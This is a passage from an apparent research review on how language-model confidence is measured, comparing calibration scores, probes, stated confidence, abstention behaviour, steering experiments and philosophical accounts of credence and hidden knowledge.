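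The uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. For stated confidence, the three parts give 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724, slightly above the reported 0.1713 because scores vary within bins. Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, despite having the highest ECE. Giving every question a score of 0.2815 would produce an ECE of 0, better than all three measures, but a Brier score of 0.2023, worse than all three.

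Stated confidence looks well calibrated here because its values lie close to the base rate. Ghosh and colleagues produced these values by converting the models' verbal labels into probabilities and recalibrating them for each combination of model and question set. In 9 of the 10 combinations, the recalibrated values never exceeded 0.5. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086 before recalibration and 0.83 afterwards. The researchers attribute the higher figure mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. These differences probably also explain some of the resolution in the table, since a score based only on the model and question set would already have some resolution.

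The audit also tested whether stated confidence stays the same when the form of the request changes. The three formats were a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The plan required rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the formats. The actual values were 0.13 for numbers and labels, −0.07 for numbers and passing, and 0.25 for labels and passing.

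The low correlations are partly to be expected because the numerical ratings barely varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. But the models also passed in 26.8% of the cases with a rating of 90 or higher. If p is the probability of a correct answer, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than the zero points for passing whenever p exceeds two-thirds. If the ratings are probabilities of being correct, as they seem to be, then the rating, the decision to pass, or both were mistaken in these cases.

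The probes in this audit predicted whether a model's answers agreed with each other, not whether they were correct. Ghosh and colleagues labelled a question "inconsistent" if its semantic entropy was above the median for its model and question set, and trained probes on the state of the last prompt token. For factual recall, the probes first reached an AUROC of 0.65 at about 7% of the model's depth on average, compared with 28% for mathematics. These figures come from a finer set of measurements that the researchers designed after seeing the planned results. In 9 of the 11 combinations of model and recall question set, the probe at this early layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question, so its early success doesn't show that the model detects almost at once whether it can recall a fact.

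At its best layer, the probe beat the word classifier in all 11 combinations, but the researchers had included only combinations where the probe won at some layer. On the easiest mathematics problems, where the words predicted little, the probe was ahead from the first layer where it succeeded onwards. The probes also tracked sampling agreement moderately well in most combinations, but this is weak evidence of a common underlying state because they were trained to predict that agreement.

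### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the difference in the internal states of models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers, the same quantity that P(IK) estimates. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when a prompt asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85%. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

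Perpendicular directions can still give related scores. If a hidden state consisted of two numbers that were always equal, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be perpendicular but give identical scores. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each property and compared the sets. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two sets' scores was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. In these models, the two probes seem to use largely different information, with a modest overlap.

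The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar built the directions from differences of averages, the cosine rose to 0.26 under the prompt that asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 under a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to reasoning disrupting the confidence direction. But they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the cause. The prompts' different wording might be the cause, as it was for Noël's directions.

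Miao and Ungar built a stated-confidence direction for Mistral-7B from prompts that told the model how confident to be, for instance that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. Adding this direction to the model's hidden states raised its average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 23.1%. The direction controls the rating, but it may represent how a prompt tells the model to rate itself more than any assessment of the problem. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer on each question, which cut Mistral's ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. After this steering, the rating largely reflects the probe's estimate.

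### Four measures after a follow-up message

Comparing measures before and after the same event is a better test of whether they agree than correlating them once. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models a short factual question and then sent a follow-up message that asked for the answer again, agreed with the model, or challenged it and offered either a false answer or the correct one. Tran trained a linear probe to predict whether the first answer was correct, using the average last-layer state of the answer's tokens, and then scored the second answer with the same probe without retraining it.

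Qwen2.5-7B got 59.5% of 200 trivia questions right at first. After the follow-up, accuracy and the average change in each measure were:

| Follow-up | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| False answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
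| Correct answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Pushback lowered stated confidence and raised answer probability every time, including when accuracy rose by 25 points after the correct answer and when it fell by 15 points after the false one. After the false answer, the expected calibration error of stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38, that of answer probability worsened from 0.23 to 0.41, and that of P(True) hardly changed. A researcher who recorded only one of these measures could therefore have reported that pushback improves calibration, worsens it or barely affects it. This exact pattern appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, but the measures also disagreed in four other models.

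When Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average. It rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model switched to it, and fell by about 0.35 when a false answer led the model to abandon a correct one. A measure of truth should not rise when the model keeps a wrong answer, so Tran calls the score a "persistence readout", meaning that it was associated with the answer the model kept. Tran does not claim that the score reflects a psychological state or causes the answer.

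"Persistence" is a cautious name, but it doesn't fit all the results, since the largest rise came when the model changed its answer. The same pattern would appear if the score still partly tracked correctness and also rose for some reason in the second turn.

At first the rise on persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the probe had been scoring questions from its own training data. On Qwen2.5-7B it ranked every correct first answer to those questions above every wrong one, so the wrong answers presumably began with scores near 0 and had little room to fall. Tran then retrained the probes without the test questions. The rise remained on Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and, once Tran had removed repeated text from the answers, on Llama-3-8B (0.20). It did not replicate on four other models. The change was negative on Mistral-7B and Phi-4, its sign depended on the message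 on Qwen2.5-14B, and it was too small to distinguish from zero on Qwen2-7B. Tran found the persistence pattern by exploring the data after the study's two original hypotheses had failed to meet their pre-registered standards.

### One state or several

Tran concludes that two measures cannot both estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different interventions and disagree about the same conversation. If every measure depended only on that confidence and rose whenever it rose, no message could raise one measure and lower another for the same answer.

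The argument depends on results for individual answers, because averages can mislead. If q rose on some questions and fell on others, a measure already near its maximum would show mainly the falls, so its average could drop while another measure's average rose. In an early run, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 questions and was then asked to answer again. On 172 of them, answer probability rose but stated confidence did not. Stated confidence fell on 51 of those 172, which contradicts the assumption that both measures depend on q alone.

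A defender of a single state can give up that assumption and treat each measure as a noisy or partial reading of q. Stated confidence may also respond to the number of turns, for instance, and answer probability to how easily the model repeats itself. The two measures could then move in opposite directions even though both respond to q.

This reply is compatible with very low correlations. If two measures correlate with q at r₁ and r₂ and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at r₁r₂. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Two such measures that each correlated with q at 0.37 would produce about that figure. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness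 to models that give nearly every answer the same high rating, and describe stated confidence as a lossy channel from internal confidence to text. But the result is equally compatible with the two measures tracking mostly separate quantities.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to remove from one measure what it shares with another and test what the remainder predicts. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removed from stated confidence what it shares with answer probability, using four models and two sets of questions. If stated confidence were a noisy reading of the evidence behind answer probability, the remainder should predict nothing. It did not predict correctness (median AUROC 0.49), but it did predict whether the model would later withhold its answer (0.64). So stated confidence contains something systematic besides that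 evidence, though this may not guide the decision to withhold. There could still be a single state, q, if q is a poor guide to correctness. Stated confidence and the decision to withhold might then both reflect q, while answer probability mostly reflects something else.

With four measures, the idea of a single state makes a testable prediction. If their errors are independent, the correlations must satisfy

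r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because each product equals the product of all four measures' correlations with q. If measures 1 and 2 correlate at 0.5, measures 3 and 4 also correlate at 0.5, and every other pair correlates at 0.1, the first product is 0.25 and the others are 0.01. One state with independent errors could not produce this. The choice of measures matters, however. Answer probability and semantic entropy both derive from the model's next-token probabilities, and a probe trained on agreement imitates agreement, so these measures may share errors even if a common state exists.

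Training one confidence measure to match another doesn't settle whether the two originally reflected the same information. Cacioli fine-tuned the Gemma model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were correct. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774 in an exploratory run, after the pre-registered version had failed. This shows that a model can learn to report such information, but not that its earlier ratings already reflected it imprecisely. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, found that a trained estimator beat stated confidence by 0.161 in AUROC on familiar tasks, even when the stated confidence had been trained for accuracy. They infer that internal representations hold more information about confidence than the model's words do. But their estimator was an entire language model with all its weights retrained, so part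 of its advantage may come from what it learned in training.

The most direct evidence would come from changing the proposed state. A researcher could copy it from a question the model usually gets right into a matched question it usually gets wrong, then repeat every measure. If all the measures depend on this state, stated confidence, P(True), answer probability and agreement should all rise, though perhaps by different amounts. If only stated confidence rises, the state is part of how the model gives a rating. Miao and Ungar's steering experiment comes close to this test. When they steered models that were both rating and solving a problem, larger changes in the rating came with larger drops in accuracy, so the steering affected more than the rating. But these results cover only ratings and accuracy, so they don't show whether answer probability, P(True) and agreement would also have changed.

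## Credence and subjective certainty

Some measures of confidence may disagree because they measure different things. A teacher who has marked hundreds of a pupil's sums and found about 70% of them right can forecast that the pupil's next answer has a 70% chance of being right. The pupil's credence, or degree of belief, is how sure the pupil is of that answer, and the pupil may be almost sure or may be guessing. A feeling of certainty is also different from credence, because people are confident of thousands of things, such as that Paris is in France, without feeling anything about them at the time.

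A credence also differs from a belief about a chance. When a tossed coin is hidden under someone's hand, the chance that it shows heads is already 0 or 1, but a person who hasn't looked can reasonably have a credence of 50%. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes being 99% sure that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. Some philosophers, however, identify credences with thoughts about one kind of probability, the degree to which one's evidence supports a claim. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz) defends this view against a difficult case, in which people know that their evidence is strong but not whether it supports the claim or counts against it. These people seem to have a middling credence without thinking that the evidence makes the claim about 50% probable.

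### Why a calibrated probe gives a forecast

A probe for correctness learns from labels that record which of a model's answers were right, so its score, even when calibrated, depends on which questions the model was answering.

In the worked example of a linear probe, one hidden state had a total of w·h + b = 1.0, and so a score of 0.73. The total is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). By Bayes' theorem, the correct log-odds for a state have two parts:

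log-odds = ln(frequency of the state among right answers / frequency among wrong answers) + ln(share right / share wrong)

If half the training answers were right, the second part is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. If the same model then answers a harder set of questions and gets a fifth of them right, the second part is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. If right and wrong answers each still produce the same mix of hidden states as before, a probe fitted to the harder questions has the same weights w, and its constant b is lower by 1.39. The log-odds for the same state fall from 1.0 to −0.39, and the score falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.39), or about 0.40.

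The share of answers with a given internal state that are right depends on how many of the model's answers are right overall. Suppose the state accompanies 27% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, 135 right answers and 50 wrong ones come with the state, so 73% of the answers with the state are right. If it gets only 200 right, the counts are 54 and 80, and the share falls to 40%.

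Both probes are calibrated on their own questions, and the model is in the same state in both cases. If the score were the model's credence, the model would be both 73% and 40% sure of the same answer. A defender might say that only the first part of the log-odds belongs to the model and the second comes from the probe. That is reasonable, but the defender must then give up the claim that the probability itself is the model's.

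Changing the questions can cause a similar problem in practice. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used labelled questions from one trivia collection to convert the P(True) scores of small open models into probabilities of being right. Moon then applied the conversion to another collection, which covers popular and obscure subjects equally. The converted scores exceeded 0.75 on 29% of these questions, but on average fewer than 75% of the answers to them were right. The collections probably differ in more than the share of right answers, so the base rate may be only part of the explanation.

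### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers are doing when they say, for example, that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They defend three claims:

- The semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally, as descriptions of the model's credences.
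- The metaphysical claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.
- The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may fail to measure them.

Keeling and Street argue for the semantic claim by elimination. They say such statements can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because they are about films and capitals, not tokens. They add that researchers want more than a useful number, since many say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This argument fits papers about honesty better than papers that aim only to flag likely errors, and Keeling and Street allow for exceptions.

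Keeling and Street use "credence" in the mentalist sense, for a real internal state that, together with preferences, causes behaviour. On the rival behaviourist view, common in economics, a credence is a number that an observer derives from an agent's consistent choices. The mentalist case for credences in language models is that credences might best explain certain abilities, such as keeping track of a simulated environment. Keeling and Street reply that learned patterns in language might explain these abilities just as well. They count truth probes as some evidence of attitudes to propositions, but not necessarily of beliefs. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could predict truth from those desires. A state could also represent a claim as true without representing any degree of confidence in it.

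Keeling and Street question each technique for measuring a model's credence in turn. The confidence a model states is one of several reports that random sampling might have produced. How often it gives an answer over repeated trials depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. If the score for "yes" is 1 higher than the score for "no", and these are the only options, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is not arbitrary, but they see no positive reason yet to think that even the frequencies at that temperature reflect a credence.

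Using token probabilities to measure credence requires what they call a bridge principle, a rule for turning probabilities of words into credences in propositions. The best candidate they consider divides the probability of "yes" and its equivalents by the total probability of "yes", "no" and their equivalents. They reject it because "probably" and "perhaps" also express attitudes to the claim, and because a model can give different probabilities to the same answer when a question is reworded.

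Hofweber and colleagues defend this same formula as a definition of credence:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the rest to other replies has a credence of 0.75 (0.6 out of 0.8). The definition leaves out "probably" because the word is a comment on the speaker's own confidence. Including such comments would partly assume an answer to the separate question of whether they match the model's credence.

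This is a good reason for the exclusion, but the formula may then use only a small part of the model's probability. If a model gives "probably" 0.9, "yes" 0.09 and "no" 0.01, the formula gives it a credence of 0.9. If the values for "yes" and "no" are swapped, its credence falls to 0.1, although its most likely reply is still "probably". Hofweber and colleagues also say that the formula would not work for a model that can lie.

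The other objections have partial replies. People's answers also vary with the wording of a question, and nobody concludes from this that people have no credences, so the same variation in a model is stronger evidence against precise credences than against credences of any kind. Researchers can avoid the randomness of stated confidence by always taking the most likely token, but they would still need to show that the stated confidence is connected to a credence.

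### Coherence and response to evidence

Another approach is to look at what a credence does. It should roughly obey the axioms of probability, change appropriately with new evidence, and guide choices given what is at stake. Evidence that a model's internal state does these things would help answer Keeling and Street.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested whether the probabilities that models report obey the axioms of probability. The researchers built a set of 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. GPT-4o wrote the claims, and the researchers checked them by hand. They asked seven models, the newest from 2024, how likely each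 claim was, and averaged five replies.

The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total was off by more than 10 percentage points for 59% of claims and by more than 15 points for 46%. Across the seven models, these shares averaged 72% and 64%. A model should also give a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original, and a more general version a higher one. GPT-4o's probabilities were in the right order for 66% of the specific versions and 74% of the general ones. Asking the models to think step by step hardly changed the averages.

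Some of the ordering failures may be ties, which Freedman and Toni counted as errors. The prompt also told the models to prefer moderate probabilities when unsure, but this doesn't explain the wrong totals, because moving 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% leaves the sum unchanged. A more serious limitation is that Freedman and Toni wanted the models to estimate the objective probability of each claim, not to report their own uncertainty. The results show that the models' estimates were incoherent, but this is evidence against coherent credences only if the estimates express credences. Hofweber and colleagues add that coherence is a fair standard only for models trained to be truthful. A model trained only to continue internet text, which often contradicts itself, may be performing that task correctly when it is incoherent.

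Researchers can apply the same test to probes, but incoherence is then even harder to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training probes on several related claims, with a penalty for incoherent scores. If the scores remain very incoherent, the model may have no beliefs about these claims, or it may have beliefs that the probes missed. Coherent scores are also ambiguous, because the penalty trains the probes to produce them.

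Less is known about whether models' credences respond properly to evidence. An observation that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should multiply the odds by four, and so move a credence from 0.2 to 0.5. Testing whether models follow this rule requires evidence of known strength. Tran's follow-up messages, which lowered stated confidence even when they supplied the correct answer, had no definite strength. Neither does a request to think again, which *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used on three models. In that study, whether a model kept its answer was correlated with its stated confidence, but the two measures differed considerably.

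### Choices and stakes

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence guides its choice to answer or abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers rescaled the probability of its chosen option to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them.

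GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it later abstained on. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as a question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Because the researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain, this is better evidence of a credence than calibration alone. But they used labelled answers to set the confidence scale, so a different rescaling would change the 77% figure, just as a different base rate changes a probe's score.

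Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B. They used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly when it could also have abstained. In half of these, the model had given its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and in the other half the two probabilities were close. To get the steering direction, they subtracted the model's mean activations on the second half from those on the first. On other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering against this direction and 7.0% with the strongest steering along it. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of this effect to probability moving from the option to abstain to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to abstention.

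But the direction marks the difference between questions where the model was far from abstaining and questions where it was close to abstaining. Pushing along it, or along the direction Lavi and colleagues chose for its effect on declining, might make the model answer more often without making it more certain of its answers. The statistical analysis does not rule this out, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. A direction built from the first round, where the model could not abstain, would give a cleaner test.

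In Kumaran's comparison of stated confidence with answer probability, stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models tested, although it was worse than the rescaled probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to distinguish a forecast of correctness from whatever guides a model's choice to answer or abstain. In Gemma, a probe on the internal state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information it added to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

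A credence should also combine with the stakes to guide decisions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering then has the higher expected score when one's credence in the answer is above t. At a credence of 0.7, one should answer if t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9.

Moon stated this rule to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the stakes from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

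A model that abstains at a constant, high rate may have low credences. OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when Moon made it answer these questions, it got only 32% right. If it was less than 50% sure of each answer, it was correct to abstain at every threshold. Low credences do not explain the reversals Moon found without the added line, in which a model abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one. These occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one version. No fixed credence would justify them, though the stated threshold might itself have changed the credence.

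Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, so they hardly applied the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability. Their failure with their own answers is therefore less informative about credences, since a model could have a credence and still be unable to apply the rule to it.

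Larger models respond more to stakes, but not accurately. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But even when its rescaled confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best at getting it to abstain. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study also abstained more as the threshold t rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

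Training on the rule did not reliably fix the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75, where it answered about 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the model answered 93–94% of them. A request for brevity is not evidence that an answer is right, so the training did not simply teach the model to compare a credence with a threshold.

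### How a model produces a stated confidence

Keeling and Street asked for a mechanism that would connect a report of confidence to an internal state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, identified part of one, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence with a phrase such as "almost certain". The state at the line break depends only on earlier text, so it cannot reflect the request. Steering that state still raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering the state at the last token before the rating worked mainly in layers 30–35, and steering the state at the token just after the line break had no effect.

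Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the state at the line break carried confidence or only the content of the answer by copying that state between questions. Copying it from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. The researchers also blocked the attention links through which the rating could draw on earlier tokens. In a shortened prompt, cutting the link to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while cutting the links to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as it has finished writing it, and to retrieve this assessment when asked for a rating.

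The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while a linear probe on the state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The extra information in that state may also include the question's topic or difficulty, which could affect a rating even if the model doesn't evaluate the answer. Probes could also decode confidence at positions where steering had no effect.

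This mechanism could plausibly produce the reported confidence, but a different one may guide abstention. The abstention study, also on Gemma 3 27B, steered the model's state at the last token before the answer. In the rating study, steering at that position did not change the stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and directions. Still, a single credence should affect both the confidence the model reports and whether it answers. Researchers could test whether the state at the line break affects both by steering it and then letting the model withdraw its answer.

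### Whether anything is felt

Passing all these tests would not show that a model feels certain. A spam filter can leave a message for its user to judge when the message's spam score is neither high nor low. The filter is then acting on a measure of uncertainty, but few people think it feels unsure. The tests concern what a state does, and people disagree about whether that determines if there is a feeling.

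Functionalism is the view that a state's role in a system determines what kind of mental state it is. Keeling and Street note that someone can accept functionalism about credences but not about feelings, and so can hold that a language model has credences but no experiences. They add that Hilary Putnam originally applied functionalism to all mental states, while Jerry Fodor's later theory treated only attitudes such as beliefs and desires as computational. On Putnam's broader view, the experiments on abstention and ratings are relevant to felt certainty, but researchers would still have to find the role that distinguishes felt certainty from unnoticed confidence.

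Two well-known theories of consciousness offer more specific accounts of what that role might be. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many processes, such as reasoning, memory and report, can use its content at once. A confidence signal would then need to reach all of these processes, and the rough comparison of the two Gemma experiments gives some reason to doubt that a single signal does. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. A signal at the line break that represented only the quality of the answer would not meet this condition, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process they describe is introspection in a stronger sense.

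According to other theories, consciousness depends on biology or on the system's physical causal structure. If one of these theories is right, two systems could choose and report in the same way while only one of them felt anything, and no experiment on steering or abstention would distinguish them. A model's statement that it feels certain would not settle whether it feels anything either. Keeling and Street set aside models' reports of their credences because models learn to imitate human language, and people often write that they feel certain.

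## Knowledge that a probe finds and the model does not state

People can be certain of something false, but they cannot know it. Most philosophers also hold that to know a claim, a person must believe it, and the belief must not be true by luck. Someone who happens to glance at a stopped clock when it shows the right time has a true belief about the time but does not know it. Philosophers disagree about what rules out luck. Some require good reasons, and others require that the belief come from a reliable process, such as normal eyesight in good light.

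In a much weaker sense, a system has information about a fact if someone could work out the fact by examining the system. A library has information about the population of Lima in 1900 but no belief about it, so the library is not uncertain when two of its books give different figures. Tree rings record a tree's age very reliably and would pass a test of reliability alone, even though trees have no beliefs.

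Most people would say that a person who cannot recall an actor's name still knows it, because she rejects wrong names, recognises the right one when she hears it, and often remembers it an hour later. So someone can fail to state an answer and still know it, but she counts as knowing the name because of what she can do with it herself.

### The argument for hidden knowledge

Researchers who report hidden knowledge treat a language model like this person and not like the library. Their argument has four steps:

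1. On some questions, a probe on the model's hidden states picks out the right answer.
2. On the same questions, the model's output is wrong.
3. So the hidden states contain information about the right answer that the output does not express.
4. A model whose states contain this information knows the answer.

If all four steps hold, the model knows more than it states. Step 3 depends on whether "output" means the one answer the model writes, many sampled answers, or the probabilities behind them. Step 4 infers that the model knows something because it has the information, and the library example shows that this inference needs a reason.

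### Choosing among a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They read the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

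They sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one, without formally defining knowledge. If the probe's choices are right more often than the model's usual answers, they conclude that the model's internal encoding does not match its behaviour. The probe improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

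Part of that gain follows from how the questions were grouped. When the most frequent answer is wrong by definition, always choosing it scores zero, so almost any other rule does better. Also, the probe could succeed only if the model had produced the right answer at least once, so results on these questions are stronger evidence that the model chooses poorly among the answers it produces than that it knows answers it never gives.

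### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out a further problem. A probe that judges single answers may detect only that the model is unsure, and recognising a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one. They therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers to one question:

K = correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

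If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that score. External scores use only token probabilities, while internal scores may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

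| Answer | Correct | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By this definition, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to the probe. But the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" only 8%. These low probabilities don't affect the result because the definition depends only on the order of the scores. A person who thought "Volvo" was the second most likely of six answers, but only 8% likely, would hardly count as knowing that Volvo makes the bus.

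Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. The probe had a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

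On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The probe is unlikely to have succeeded by chance, because their counts imply that spouse questions had over 200 different candidate answers on average.

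An effect of wording is harder to rule out. In the probe's training data, the model had given the correct answers in exactly the dataset's wording. The correct answers that the researchers added later also used that wording, while the wrong candidates all came from the model. The probe might therefore have learned to favour names written as they are in the dataset. Adding wrong names in the same form, such as other authors from the dataset, would test this.

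The practical gain was also small. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

### A verdict lost at the threshold

Later research has looked at where the information is lost. Villuri and colleagues define knowing a label as the degree to which a linear probe can predict it. They traced the verdicts of their model that answered YES on all 1,200 trials. Before answering, a model scores both YES and NO. The margin is the YES score minus the NO score, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0.

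Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. With a threshold of 0, the model answers YES to all four and is right about two. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a threshold of 3.5 would make every answer right.

The real model came close to this pattern. Its margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

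They distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about the truth:

| Failure | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | high | high | move the threshold |
| Misaligned readout | near 0.5 | high | use the hidden states |
| Absent signal | low | about as low | none from reading the states |

The small model fails mainly because its threshold is shifted. Some misalignment accounts for the remaining gap of 0.076 between margin and probe. In related models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gap was only about 0.01. Villuri and colleagues asked the small model where an ant ends up after a number of moves on a grid. For four to six moves, the signal was almost absent, with the margin reaching 0.54 and the probe 0.58. For two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the hidden states contained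 information that the output largely missed.

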